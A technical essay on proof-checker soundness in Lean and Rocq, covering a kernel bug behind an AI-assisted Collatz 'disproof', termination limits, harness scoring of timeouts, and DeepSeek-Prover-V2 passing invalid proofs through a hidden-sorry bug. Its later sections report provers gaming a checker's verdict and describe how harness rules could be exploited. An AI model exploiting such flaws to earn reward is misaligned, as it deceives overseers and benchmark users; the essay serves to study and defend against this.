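The first theorem depends on the second. Suppose that `Nat → Nat` and `Bool → Nat` counted as equal types. The function `fun n : Nat => n + 1` would then also have type `Bool → Nat`, and applying it to `true` would be well typed. But one step of reduction gives `true + 1`, which is ill typed. The second theorem also justifies comparing `f a` with `g b` part by part. If `f` and `g` are equal, their types should be equal too, so `a` and `b` have the same type and can be compared. This argument also uses a third theorem, unique typing, by which any two types of the same term are equal.

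In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2019), Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to verify a type checker for a large part of Rocq itself, as part of the MetaCoq project. Their definition of equality refers to reduction but not to types, so they could prove the properties of reduction first, before reasoning about types. One such property is that whenever a term reduces in two different ways, further steps can bring the two results back together. It follows that two equal function types reduce to a common form. Since a function type only reduces to another function type, part by part, the corresponding parts of the two types must be equal.

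In Lean, equality cannot be defined before typing. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, so the definition of equality needs types. Typing also needs equality, since a term of type `Vec Nat (2 + 3)` also has type `Vec Nat 5`. A proof about either therefore has to handle both at once. Two proofs of the same statement can also be equal without reducing to a common term.

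Carneiro (2018), in *unique typing*, announced a proof on Lean's forum, and said when asked that it was subtle and not yet formalized in Lean. The proof appeared the next year in Carneiro's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, which breaks the circle by sorting typing derivations into numbered stages. The induction works only if substituting a term from stage j into a term from stage i gives a term at stage max(i, j), but the result is only guaranteed to be at stage i + j. With i = 3 and j = 2, the result must be at stage 3 but is only guaranteed to be at stage 5. *Lean4Lean* therefore lists unique typing and the theorem about function types as conjectures.

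Lean's consistency does not depend on these conjectures, because the consistency proof can interpret Lean's types as sets without using unique typing. But in a 2025 abstract on *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro says that unique typing helps to justify some of the kernel's optimisations. Nobody has shown that these optimisations go wrong, and Carneiro still expects the conjectures to hold. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports rumours from December 2026 that an AI has completed this part of the theory, though nobody has published the result.

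In summer 2026 Breitner had Claude build an experimental checker that did without these theorems and justified each of its steps in set theory. Before reducing `(fun x => b) a`, the checker had to show that `a` belonged to the function's domain, and it could not conclude this from the fact that the whole expression had a type. It had to infer the types and compare them again at every such step, extra work that Breitner calls the "certification tax". This work and the bookkeeping for the set theory made the checker too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it before writing the verified checker con-leche.

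Even a finished proof would be about the ideal relation, which kernels only approximate. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, has two tests, one named for the term before a reduction step and the other for the term after it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, one checker accepts the first and rejects the second. The arena allows either verdict on each test.

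### Equations between untyped terms

So far "untyped" has described a checker that ignores types for speed, even though all the terms have them. In some logics, such as that of Aaron Stump's proof assistant Cedille, the equations that users state and prove are themselves about untyped terms. Cedille treats types as descriptions of programs that exist without them, and it compares two terms by erasing their type annotations and comparing what is left. In Cedille, an equation between t and u makes sense even if they have different types, or if u has no type yet.

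If t has type T and a user proves that t equals u, Cedille lets them use u at type T. This is useful for converting data. For example, a function that turns a list with a recorded length into a plain list would ordinarily take the list apart and rebuild it. In Cedille, the two kinds of list can have the same underlying form once the lengths are erased. The user can then prove that the function always returns its input unchanged and use that proof to give the identity function the conversion's type, so the conversion takes no time.

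Comparing terms without checking their types lets programs acquire types they would not otherwise have. For example, under the false assumption that the identity function equals some program that runs forever, that program gets the identity function's type. Cedille also accepts any program as a proof that a term equals itself, so programs that run forever can have types even without a false assumption. A checker that compares such terms by running them may never finish. A term can also have several unrelated types. Stump showed that the logic is still consistent.

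A kernel with a missing check can let a term change type without any proof, whereas Cedille first requires a proof of an equation.

### A toy kernel that reads the wrong record

Take two record types, each with one field:

```lean
structure Holds : Type where
  proof : True

structure Fails : Type where
  proof : False
```

`True` has a trivial proof, `True.intro`, so anyone can build a record `h` of type `Holds`. Nobody can build a record of type `Fails`, because that would require a proof of `False`.

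In Lean's core language, an expression that reads a field has three parts: the name of a record type, the position of the field (counting from 0), and the record to read from. The expression "field 0 of `Fails`, read from h" is malformed because h has type `Holds`. A correct kernel infers the type of h, compares it with the type named in the expression, and rejects the expression because the two differ.

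Now suppose a toy kernel doesn't compare the two names. It looks up `Fails`, gets False as the type of field 0, and accepts the expression as a proof of False, from which every theorem follows.

Running the computation would not reveal the mistake. To reduce the expression, the toy kernel takes whatever is at position 0 in h, which is `True.intro`. The reduction rule in *Type Checking in Lean 4* also selects by position and ignores the name of the record type. This is correct for well-typed terms, because the name always matches. Here, reduction turns a supposed proof of False into a proof of True without any error, so it does not preserve the type. An untyped comparison would then treat the two terms as equal.

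Lean's actual kernel compares the names when it checks such an expression. An attacker could get a malformed one past it only by putting it somewhere the kernel never checks.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with a positive whole number and keep repeating one step: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample.

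On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a repository with a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576 in Lean's bug tracker. The reduction showed that the "disproof" contained no discovery about numbers, since the same trick would also have proved the conjecture.

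The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. These are types whose definition uses the new type inside another one. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree in which each node holds a list of trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To handle this, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, say `ListTree`, with the same constructors as `List` but with trees as its elements. It checks `Tree` and `ListTree` together as two types that refer to each other, then replaces `ListTree` with `List Tree` in the rules it generates for the new type. Lean 3 did this translation outside the kernel. *Lean4Lean* explains that this was slow and did not cover every case, so Lean 4's developers moved it into the kernel.

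The problem arises when the outer type has a phantom parameter, one that none of its fields mentions. For example, a record type `Labelled α n` might have a single field of type α, so that the number n is just a label. If a definition of trees uses `Labelled Tree 7`, the auxiliary type has a field for the tree but doesn't contain the 7. The kernel checked the auxiliary type as if that covered the original, so it never checked the 7. An attacker could put an ill-typed term in that position, and the kernel would then put it back into a definition it had already accepted. Everything the kernel later did with that definition depended on its parts being well typed.

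The ill-typed term in Kumar's proof was much like the one in the toy example. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes it as an expression that reads a field of one record type from a value of an unrelated type. The page calls this expression "merely the payload" because the missing check was on the parameter.

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls the fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Breitner likewise found the theory of nested types plausible and the bookkeeping in the code "hairy". *Lean4Lean* had already warned in 2024 that soundness bugs had appeared as the kernel gained new features, including nested inductive types and built-in field reading, the two that Kumar's proof combined.

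An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug, because the frontend checks the parameter and reports an error. The proof relied on a metaprogram that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly and avoid the frontend. The kernel therefore has to catch such terms itself.

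### Why the second checker accepted it too

Kumar's repository also passed a version of the independent checker nanoda that was about a week old. nanoda checked the phantom parameter, but it accepted the malformed term because it did not compare the record type named in a field-reading expression with the type of the record. Lean's kernel would have rejected the term but did not check it. Jeremy Chen had reported the flaw in nanoda, and a fix was in place about a week before Gopinathan's report.

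The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code, which lacked the check. De Moura expects that attempting to prove lean4lean correct, as planned, would have exposed the bug, but the proof had not yet reached inductive types.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel*, takes the episode as evidence against storing proof terms and rechecking them. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda missed this one too. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence in favor of rechecking. An AI system at OpenAI found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. People were already looking for those mistakes, so nanoda was not the first to detect them, but it would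 have rejected a proof that relied on them. The current version of nanoda also rejects Kumar's proof.

Paulson's other argument is harder to answer. Isabelle derives inductive types and recursive functions from a few axioms, outside the kernel, so a bug in such a construction makes it fail and cannot produce a false theorem. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, where a bug can let through a false theorem. Paulson assumes that theories like Lean's are not expressive enough to derive things like recursion from a more basic calculus, though he is unsure why. But much of this can be done, at least for inductive types. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, announced in August 2026, constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones. The drawback is that the computation rules of the derived types are theorems, which somebody has to invoke, whereas the kernel applies its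 built-in rules automatically whenever it compares two terms.

### The fix and the vulnerability record

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day. The kernel now checks the types in the original nested expression before replacing it with an auxiliary type. The Lean Language Reference warns that the bug also affected comparator, and advises anyone who checks proofs from untrusted sources to update both Lean and nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

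The Lean Kernel Arena turned the exploit into a regression test. Of the 19 checkers listed on the test's page, 15 reject the bad definition. An old release of Lean and a program called parse-only accept it. Of the other two, one crashes and one gives no verdict.

Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related case that the first fix did not cover. A parameter has to stay the same throughout a type's definition, but a nested expression could contain a fixed value where the parameter belonged. Such a value is well typed, so it passes a type check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* notes that nobody has derived False from this, and the arena allows checkers to accept or reject such definitions. Lean's developers wrote a second change that makes the kernel reject them.

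On 20 August the bug was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-72844. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the catalogue entry, rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. It lists all releases before 4.32.2 and the first release candidate for 4.33.0 as affected. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to get a metaprogram to run on the victim's machine, for instance by persuading someone to build a project that depends on a malicious library.

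The entry attributes two flaws to Lean's kernel, the unchecked parameter and a failure to compare record names when reading fields. De Moura says only nanoda had the second flaw. De Moura's account fits the exploit better, because if Lean's kernel had never compared the names, the malformed expression in Kumar's proof would not have needed to be hidden in a phantom parameter.

### Did the model know about the bug in nanoda?

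Lean's kernel would have accepted any ill-typed term in the phantom position. The proof used one of the few kinds of ill-typed term that nanoda also accepted, and it appeared within days of a public report describing the weakness. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

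Release notes from Lean (2026) give some support to Breitner's suggestion. They show that on 22 July, three days before Kumar's repository appeared, the developers fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps explain why two people found bugs in Lean's kernel in the same week, but not why the hidden term matched the bug in nanoda so well. To produce that match, the model must have either studied nanoda's code or come across the report, and only a record of its work could show which. The answer affects how much protection a second kernel offers, because a model that had read the report needed to find only one new bug, whereas a model that had not read it found two and combined them in a single proof.

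The evidence suggests that the model did not cheat of its own accord. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* presents a bet between Max and Thomas on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool Lean experts for at least 48 hours. In a comment, Max says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching a company, whose product relies on a verified proof checker that Kumar had helped to write. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that no AI agent known to Breitner had tried to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, and that there had only been "publicity stunts" made to look that way, but did not name anyone. On Max's account, the Collatz proof shows what a person and a model can do together when they set out to break a kernel, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do under training. Max also says that Claude and everyone who examined the proof could tell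 that it was cheating.

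## Recursion that never ends and checking that never ends

Kumar's proof contained an ill-typed term in a place the kernel did not check. Even a well-typed definition can yield a proof of False if it calls itself forever, so kernels have to keep such functions out of the logic. The checker itself can also fail to terminate, but this is less dangerous because a checker that never returns has not accepted anything. It leads to false acceptances only if other software treats the missing verdict as a success.

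### A proof that calls itself

Suppose a user defines a function on the natural numbers by

f(n) = f(n) + 1.

In an ordinary programming language, the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 is a harmless mistake. To compute f(0), the program first has to compute f(0), and it repeats this until it runs out of memory. In a proof assistant, a definition is also an equation that proofs can use. Since f(0) is a natural number, subtracting it from both sides of f(0) = f(0) + 1 gives 0 = 1.

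Proofs are programs too, so a proof can make the same mistake. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give the example of a function `boom` that takes a number and returns a proof of False. In simplified notation, its definition is

boom(n) : False := boom(n).

The types are correct. If `boom` turns numbers into proofs of False, as declared, then `boom(n)` is a proof of False, as the right-hand side must be. So `boom(0)` proves False, and the same line would prove any other statement put in its place. The reasoning is circular because the proof assumes the theorem it is supposed to prove.

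A kernel cannot forbid all self-reference, because induction depends on it. A proof by induction is a function that builds the proof for n + 1 by calling itself on n, and stops at 0. It isn't circular, because the number shrinks with every call. The kernel therefore has to distinguish recursion that ends from recursion that doesn't, but because of the halting problem, no test can do this correctly for every function. For example, nobody knows whether a function that counts the steps n takes to reach 1 in the Collatz process returns for every positive n, because that is equivalent to the unproven Collatz conjecture.

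Kernels use a conservative termination test that also rejects some functions that do terminate. The usual test requires structural recursion, meaning that a function may call itself only on a piece of its argument, such as n when the argument is n + 1, or a list without its first element when the argument is the whole list.

### Guard checkers and recursors

In Rocq, recursive functions are part of the core language, and a kernel component called the guard checker, about 1,000 lines of OCaml, determines which ones to admit. A function that calls itself directly on n is easy to check. The check is harder when the argument first passes through a pattern match or a second function, when several functions call one another, or when the type is nested like the trees in the previous section. The guard checker must then determine whether the value that reaches the recursive call is still a piece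 of the original argument.

Tan and Forster trace the guard checker's code back to a version that Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote in 1994. Later contributors loosened the test in 2012 and 2024 to admit more of the functions people wanted to write, and tightened it in 2014 and 2022. After so many changes, there is no exact specification of what the guard checker should accept, so nobody can prove it correct. The verified Rocq checker of Sozeau and colleagues assumes that the guard checker behaves correctly.

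The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of serious bugs since version 8.0, *critical-bugs.md*. In the version 8.20 copy, five of the 49 fixed bugs concern the guard checker. Two were mistakes in numbering variables. Bruno Barras found one of these in 2008, and it had probably been there since the guard checker first appeared. Two more date from 2014, when Rocq gained a new built-in way of reading record fields and nobody fully adapted the guard checker to it. The checker skipped some arguments and did not account for records that could now contain themselves.

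The fifth came from the guard checker's rule, not from a coding error. The rule accepted functions that let users disprove propositional extensionality, the principle that equivalent statements are equal. Rocq's logic does not include that principle, so disproving it was not a contradiction in itself. But a set theory library that came with Rocq assumed the principle, so the library had been inconsistent from the start without anyone knowing. The developers tightened the rule in 2014.

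More bugs have been found since. Release notes from Rocq (2025) list "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies" among the fixes in version 9.1. Version 9.2.0, released in March 2026, fixed two more, which VulnCheck credits to Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, one of them first appeared in version 8.20, in code that looked for parameters that stay the same throughout a nested recursion. The 2024 loosening concerned the same parameters, so a change meant to accept more functions that terminate probably introduced the bug.

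Lean's kernel has no guard checker. For every inductive type it generates a recursor, a function that carries out structural recursion on that type. For the natural numbers, the recursor obeys two equations:

rec(z, s, 0) = z
rec(z, s, n + 1) = s(n, rec(z, s, n))

The user supplies z, the value at 0, and s, which computes the next value from n and the value at n. To double a number, for example, z is 0 and s adds 2 to the previous value. Neither z nor s can mention the function under construction, so only the recursor makes recursive calls, and it always steps down by one. Users still write ordinary recursive definitions, which the frontend translates into recursors. If the frontend mistranslates a definition, the kernel still checks the resulting term, and `boom` has no translation at all. (Programmers can mark a definition `unsafe` to escape this requirement, and LongCat-Flash-Prover has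 written circular proofs under that mark, but Lean's kernel does not let ordinary theorems rely on such definitions.)

*Lean4Lean* points out that this design moves the complexity into generating the recursors, and calls it premature to say which approach is simpler. One task of the code behind the Collatz "disproof" was generating recursors for nested types. In Rocq, guard checking accounts for about a tenth of the fixed bugs, so it is a recurring source of bugs but not the main one.

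### Equalities that no program can decide

A logic is normalizing if every term reduces to a final form in finitely many steps. A kernel for such a logic could in principle test definitional equality by reducing both terms completely and comparing the results, but this could take far too long. *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory* (2021) cites a theorem that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to decide equality in the typed lambda calculus, a much simpler language than Lean's. Type checking is then decidable "but not feasibly so". A checker therefore needs a time limit even if its logic is normalizing.

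Lean's definitional equality can be slow to check, and no program can decide it in every case. The proof of this uses Lean's method for defining functions such as Euclid's algorithm, whose arguments get smaller at each call but aren't pieces of the previous arguments. Lean runs these functions by recursion on a proof that the argument is accessible. A number is accessible under an ordering if every number that comes before it is accessible. Every natural number is accessible under the usual ordering, but none is if larger numbers come first, because the sequence 0, 1, 2, … then moves to an earlier number at every step and never ends.

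Carneiro's talk on *Lean4Lean* uses the reversed ordering. Kernels often have to compare terms under false assumptions, for instance inside a proof by contradiction, so let h be an assumed proof that 0 is accessible when larger numbers come first. Take any computer program M and define

f(n, h) = f(n + 1, h′) if M is still running after n steps,
f(n, h) = 0 otherwise,

where h′ is the proof, extracted from h, that n + 1 is accessible. If M halts, f(0, h) works out to 0. If M runs forever, so does the recursion. The two terms f(0, h) and 0 are therefore definitionally equal exactly if M halts, and a program that could decide every such equality would solve the halting problem. (The slides print the condition the wrong way round.)

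The example relies on proof irrelevance, the rule that all proofs of the same statement are equal. A recursor normally reduces only when its argument starts with a constructor, and h is just a variable, so f(0, h) should be stuck. But by proof irrelevance, h equals the proof made by taking h apart and putting it back together. That proof starts with a constructor, so the recursion can continue.

Lean's kernel leaves f(0, h) stuck and doesn't look for the substitution. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"* shows the effect on a small example. It states the combined equality directly, and Lean rejects it, as do 33 of the other 35 checkers. Of the remaining two, one runs out of time and one declines the test. Yet Lean accepts two related tests, one for the substitution and one for the reduction it makes possible. So Lean can accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. Carneiro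 says that this hardly ever happens in practice and that users can get round it by guiding the kernel through the middle step. Missing these equalities makes Lean reject some valid proofs, but it doesn't make Lean accept invalid ones.

### An endless proof of a true statement

Carneiro's example needs a false assumption, but *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) gives a term that reduces forever and needs only Lean's standard axioms. The term refuted a conjecture that Benjamin Werner published in 2008.

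The term combines two features of Lean's logic. The first is impredicativity, which means that a statement can make a claim about all statements, including itself. Let T be the statement that every statement implies itself, or ∀ A : Prop, A → A. Since T is a statement, a proof of T can be applied to T, or to T → T. The second feature is an operation called `cast`, which turns a proof of A into a proof of B, given a proof that A = B. If A and B are the same, `cast` disappears when the term reduces, whatever the proof of A = B is.

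The axiom of propositional extensionality makes any two true statements equal. The construction goes as follows, with `id` for the function that returns its input:

```
δ(z)    =  z (T → T) id z       turns a proof z of T into a proof of T
ω(A, a) =  cast δ to A          turns a proof a of A into a proof of A
Ω       =  δ(ω)                 a proof of T
```

Here δ is a proof of T → T. If A has a proof a, then A and T → T are both true and hence equal, so ω can relabel δ as a proof of A. Now reduce Ω:

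```
δ(ω)  →  ω (T → T) id ω  →  (cast δ to T → T) ω  →  δ(ω)
```

In the middle step, A is T → T, so the `cast` disappears and the original term comes back. When Abel and Coquand tried to reduce Ω in Lean 3, the command never finished.

Because of proof irrelevance, the kernel seldom has to reduce a proof, but checking can still fail to terminate. *Lean4Lean* wraps Ω in an inductive type and derives an equation between natural numbers, with 1 on the right-hand side, that makes the equality test run forever.

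None of this makes Lean's logic inconsistent. The function f(n) = f(n) + 1 is harmful because it asserts an equation that no number satisfies, but reducing Ω only gives Ω = Ω. Ω is an unusual proof of T, which is true and also has a very short proof.

The general reason is that Lean's consistency proof does not use normalization. The proof interprets types as sets, with False as the empty set and every well-typed term as an element of its type's set. A reduction step changes how a term is written but not which element it stands for. A proof of False would have to be an element of the empty set, so none can exist, whether or not reduction ends.

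People usually argue for Rocq's consistency through normalization. Tan and Forster explain that a proof of False would reduce to a final form starting with one of False's constructors, and there are none. This argument shows that normalization, together with a few other properties, is enough for consistency, but not that it is necessary. Rocq's recent proof-irrelevant statements also avoid the loop above, because Rocq does not let a proof-irrelevant equality convert ordinary data. Gaëtan Gilbert proved that every reduction terminates for a version of that theory without impredicativity. Abel and Coquand left the impredicative version as an open problem.

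### Time limits inside the kernel

Since some comparisons never end, a kernel needs a way to stop them. The checker lean4lean counts nested calls to its main functions and stops with an error after 1,000. This limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib. Valid proofs that replace reasoning with a long calculation are the most likely to hit it.

If a kernel reaches its limit during a check, it must abandon the whole proof. Treating an unfinished comparison as "equal" is unsound, and treating it as "not equal" can be too. Lean does not let a function extract the number from a proof that a number with some property exists, because all proofs of that statement count as equal even if they use different numbers. Ordinary data has no such restriction. If a kernel reached its limit while working out whether a type is a statement, and continued as if the answer were no, it would lift the restriction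 and could then accept a proof that two different numbers are equal.

A memory limit can even protect soundness. Exploiting the reference-count overflow in Lean's runtime required at least 18 GB of free memory, so with a 16 GB limit the checker would have crashed instead of being exploited.

### Shortcuts for slow comparisons

Developers also add shortcuts to kernels so that fewer comparisons run into the limit. Lean's kernel multiplies large numbers with a built-in routine instead of following the definition of multiplication, which repeatedly adds 1. Rocq can compare terms by evaluating them directly, by translating them into bytecode for a small virtual machine, or by compiling them to native code.

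Bugs in these evaluators make up the largest group in Coq's list, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs. In one, the virtual machine confused constructors of types that had more than 256 of them. In another, the native compiler gave two different names the same translation, which could make True and False identical. Rocq comes with a separate program, coqchk, that rechecks finished files without the virtual machine or the native compiler, and 16 of the 19 bugs did not affect it. Judging by this list, fast comparison has caused far more bugs in Rocq than recursion has.

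Shortcuts can also depend on assumptions about types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that compares `f a h b` with `f a′ h′ b′`, where h and h′ are proofs, by comparing only a with a′ and b with b′. Ignoring the proofs saves time and is correct if both terms are well typed, because the proofs' types must then agree. A bug like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" could break this shortcut. Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs then in the test suite, which has since grown to 97.

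A fast kernel can still do well on these tests. In the Lean Kernel Arena's current round, a Rust checker called nano-lean checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of computing time, while Lean's own kernel takes about 34 minutes, and nano-lean accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs. Another checker, tenet-jvm, rejects a valid proof that involves binary logarithms and accepts an invalid one. One would expect both errors if its shortcut computed a different function from the one in the file.

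### Scoring a run that ends without a verdict

A harness must handle three outcomes: the checker accepts, it rejects, or it gives no answer because it crashed or ran out of time or memory. The last outcome gives little information about the proof. On one of the arena's corner cases, for which either verdict is allowed, 15 checkers accept, 4 reject, 13 run out of time and 4 crash or decline. Lean 4.35.0 runs out of time, but a more recent nightly build accepts.

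The Lean Kernel Arena counts timeouts and crashes as "declined" and excludes them from its correctness scores. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. This is reasonable for comparing checkers, since one that crashes on an invalid proof has not accepted it. A harness that decides whether a theorem has been proved needs a stricter rule.

Suppose a prover submits 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are valid. The checker is sound and accepts 280 of the valid ones. It gives no answer on the other 20, or on 30 of the invalid ones, and rejects the remaining 670. The harness could treat the 50 unanswered proofs in several ways:

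| Rule for "no answer" | Proofs rewarded | Invalid proofs rewarded | Valid proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 330 | 30 | 0 |
| Count as failure | 280 | 0 | 20 |
| Leave out of training | 280 | 0 | 20 |
| Retry with ten times the limit, then count as failure (if this rescues 15) | 295 | 0 | 5 |

Counting unfinished checks as successes makes 9% of the rewarded proofs invalid. Training would quickly raise that share, because a file that sends the checker into an endless loop would earn the reward for any statement, true or false. The prover would learn to submit such files even if the kernel had no bugs.

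A harness can accidentally treat every proof that the checker doesn't reject as accepted. If the script looks for the word "error" in the checker's output and counts everything else as success, it will count a proof as accepted when the operating system kills the checker before it prints anything. On one of the arena's invalid proofs, a checker called sokonanoda crashes where the others reject or decline. A script that checks only for a rejection would count that crash as an acceptance. The safe rule is to give the reward only when the checker finishes normally and explicitly reports that it accepted the proof of the intended statement.

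Counting the unanswered proofs as failures loses 20 of the 300 valid ones, or about 7%. The effect on training depends on what else the prover tried. If the prover makes 32 attempts at one problem, and the checker accepts one proof but times out on another valid one, the GRPO formula from earlier gives the accepted proof about +5.6 and the slow one about −0.2, the same as a wrong proof. The prover still learns to solve the problem, but slightly favors proofs that are quick to check. If the slow proof is the only valid one, all 32 rewards are 0 and the prover learns nothing, although it has solved a hard problem. Most of the lost training signal comes from cases like this.

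Leaving unanswered proofs out of training avoids penalising slow valid proofs, but it slightly favours timeouts over honest failures, because the prover loses about 0.2 for a wrong proof and nothing for a timeout. Retrying with a higher limit is better if the computing time is available. A proof that still gets no answer should then count as a failure, since otherwise the prover could avoid the penalty with a longer loop. A limit on steps, like lean4lean's, gives the same result on every machine, whereas with a limit in seconds the same proof can pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one.

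Crashes deserve a closer look than timeouts, even when they earn no reward. Rocq 8.13.0 had a bug, fixed in the next release, that let floating-point calculations overwrite memory and run arbitrary code. According to Coq's list, anyone who triggered it by chance would probably notice, because it usually disrupted the program's normal flow. A prover that crashes its checker may therefore have come close to an exploit, and developers who record only a reward of 0 will miss the warning.

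## What provers trained on a checker's verdict have exploited

The best-documented case of a learned prover earning credit with invalid proofs is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. It comes in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each can write a Lean proof directly or reason in ordinary language first. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark taken from a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They also reported, as a surprise, that the small model, writing proofs directly, had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised the total to 62.

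Ren and colleagues described this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used library functions for cardinals (the numbers that measure the sizes of sets), while the large model did not. Both proofs they printed as examples of the technique are invalid.

### How `apply?` hid a missing proof

The tactic `apply?` is a search aid. It looks through the library for lemmas that might prove the current goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`, so that the user can carry on with the rest of the proof. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, that warning could vanish. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the sequence of events:

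1. `apply?` finds no proof and inserts a synthetic `sorry`, a kind that the frontend uses to keep going after an error. Any code that inserts one should report an error first, but `apply?` did not.
2. The frontend finds a second mistake in the proof and stops processing the theorem.
3. The error message for the second mistake includes the proof. Lean does not show messages that contain a synthetic `sorry`, since the user should already have seen an earlier error.
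4. The usual warning about `sorry` appears only when Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its store of accepted theorems. Processing has stopped before that point, so there is no warning either.

The second mistake involved cardinals. Lean sorts types into numbered universes to avoid a type of all types, and each universe level has its own type of cardinals. The model's proofs used cardinals without specifying the level. Lean normally reports an error if a proof depends on an unspecified level that the theorem's statement does not mention. That error appears with an ordinary `sorry` but not with the synthetic one, so the trick needed both mistakes.

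The resulting file produced no errors or warnings, but it defined no theorem. Zhu reproduced this with a "theorem" that states False. Lean's editor showed no problem, the project built even with a setting that turns warnings into failures, and lean4checker had nothing to recheck. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug because Lean did not recognise the supposed theorem's name, so no later proof could use it. Of the six kinds of failure set out earlier, this is the kind in which a proof appears to succeed without the kernel having approved it.

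The first printed proof concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal to one another. The problem is to show that if the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model rewrote both sides in terms of cardinals, called `apply?` on the resulting inequality, and translated back. A mathematician can see the fault without running Lean, because the proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. The claim is false without it, since a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s has ab = 4 and n = 2. In the other printed proof, the model nested several restatements of the claim and then called `apply?`.

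### How the small model came to use it

DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 if Lean verified a proof and 0 otherwise. It first trained the small model on outputs from the large model's reinforcement learning and on direct proofs collected through expert iteration, then put the small model through its own reinforcement learning. According to Zhu, the prover came across the bug by generating proofs on a very large scale and then exploited it.

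The evidence fits that explanation but does not show at which stage of training the habit formed. The large model had also trained on direct proofs from expert iteration but did not learn the cardinal trick, which suggests that the habit came from the small model's own reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek's solutions to the validation half of miniF2F include a third invalid proof. Ren and colleagues had used those problems in training, and 220 of the 222 solutions came from the stage when they were adding accepted proofs to the training data, so the invalid proof was probably in that data too. Expert iteration may have introduced the use of `apply?`, and reinforcement learning may then have made it common in the small model.

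The published scores already contained a hint. These are the results with 1,024 attempts per problem, where ProofNet is a benchmark of textbook exercises:

| Model | Mode | ProofNet-test | PutnamBench, out of 658 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Direct | 24.7% | 23 |
| 7B | With reasoning | 29.6% | 11 |
| 671B | Direct | 31.2% | 16 |
| 671B | With reasoning | 37.1% | 49 |

The small model in direct mode came last on ProofNet and miniF2F, as one would expect, but second on PutnamBench. There it solved 23 problems, compared with 11 when it used reasoning. The large model could not solve 13 of the 23. Without those 13, the small model's score would be 10, close to its score with reasoning. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that most of the 13 proofs were invalid.

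Nothing shows that the model was cheating deliberately, and in direct mode it writes no separate reasoning to inspect. In the discussion afterwards, Jason Rute suggested that the model might have treated the call to `apply?` as a legitimate step. All three theorems are true, and in the miniF2F proof the `apply?` stood in for a true inequality that the model had failed to prove. The model may simply have left gaps that the reward did not penalise.

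### How readers noticed, and which scores changed

On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, wrote in the Lean forum's thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Rute agreed that something looked wrong, because the first proof ignored most of the assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran that proof through Kimina Lean Server, another team's harness, which classed it as valid only if `sorry` is allowed.

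Auguste Poiroux tested all of DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions on Lean 4.9.0 and at first found no problem, because his test also depended on the messages Lean printed. Pietro Monticone then found the invalid proof in the validation set, and Zhu posted the minimal example of the bug the next day. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had warned that the PutnamBench proofs appeared to rely on a hidden `sorry`.

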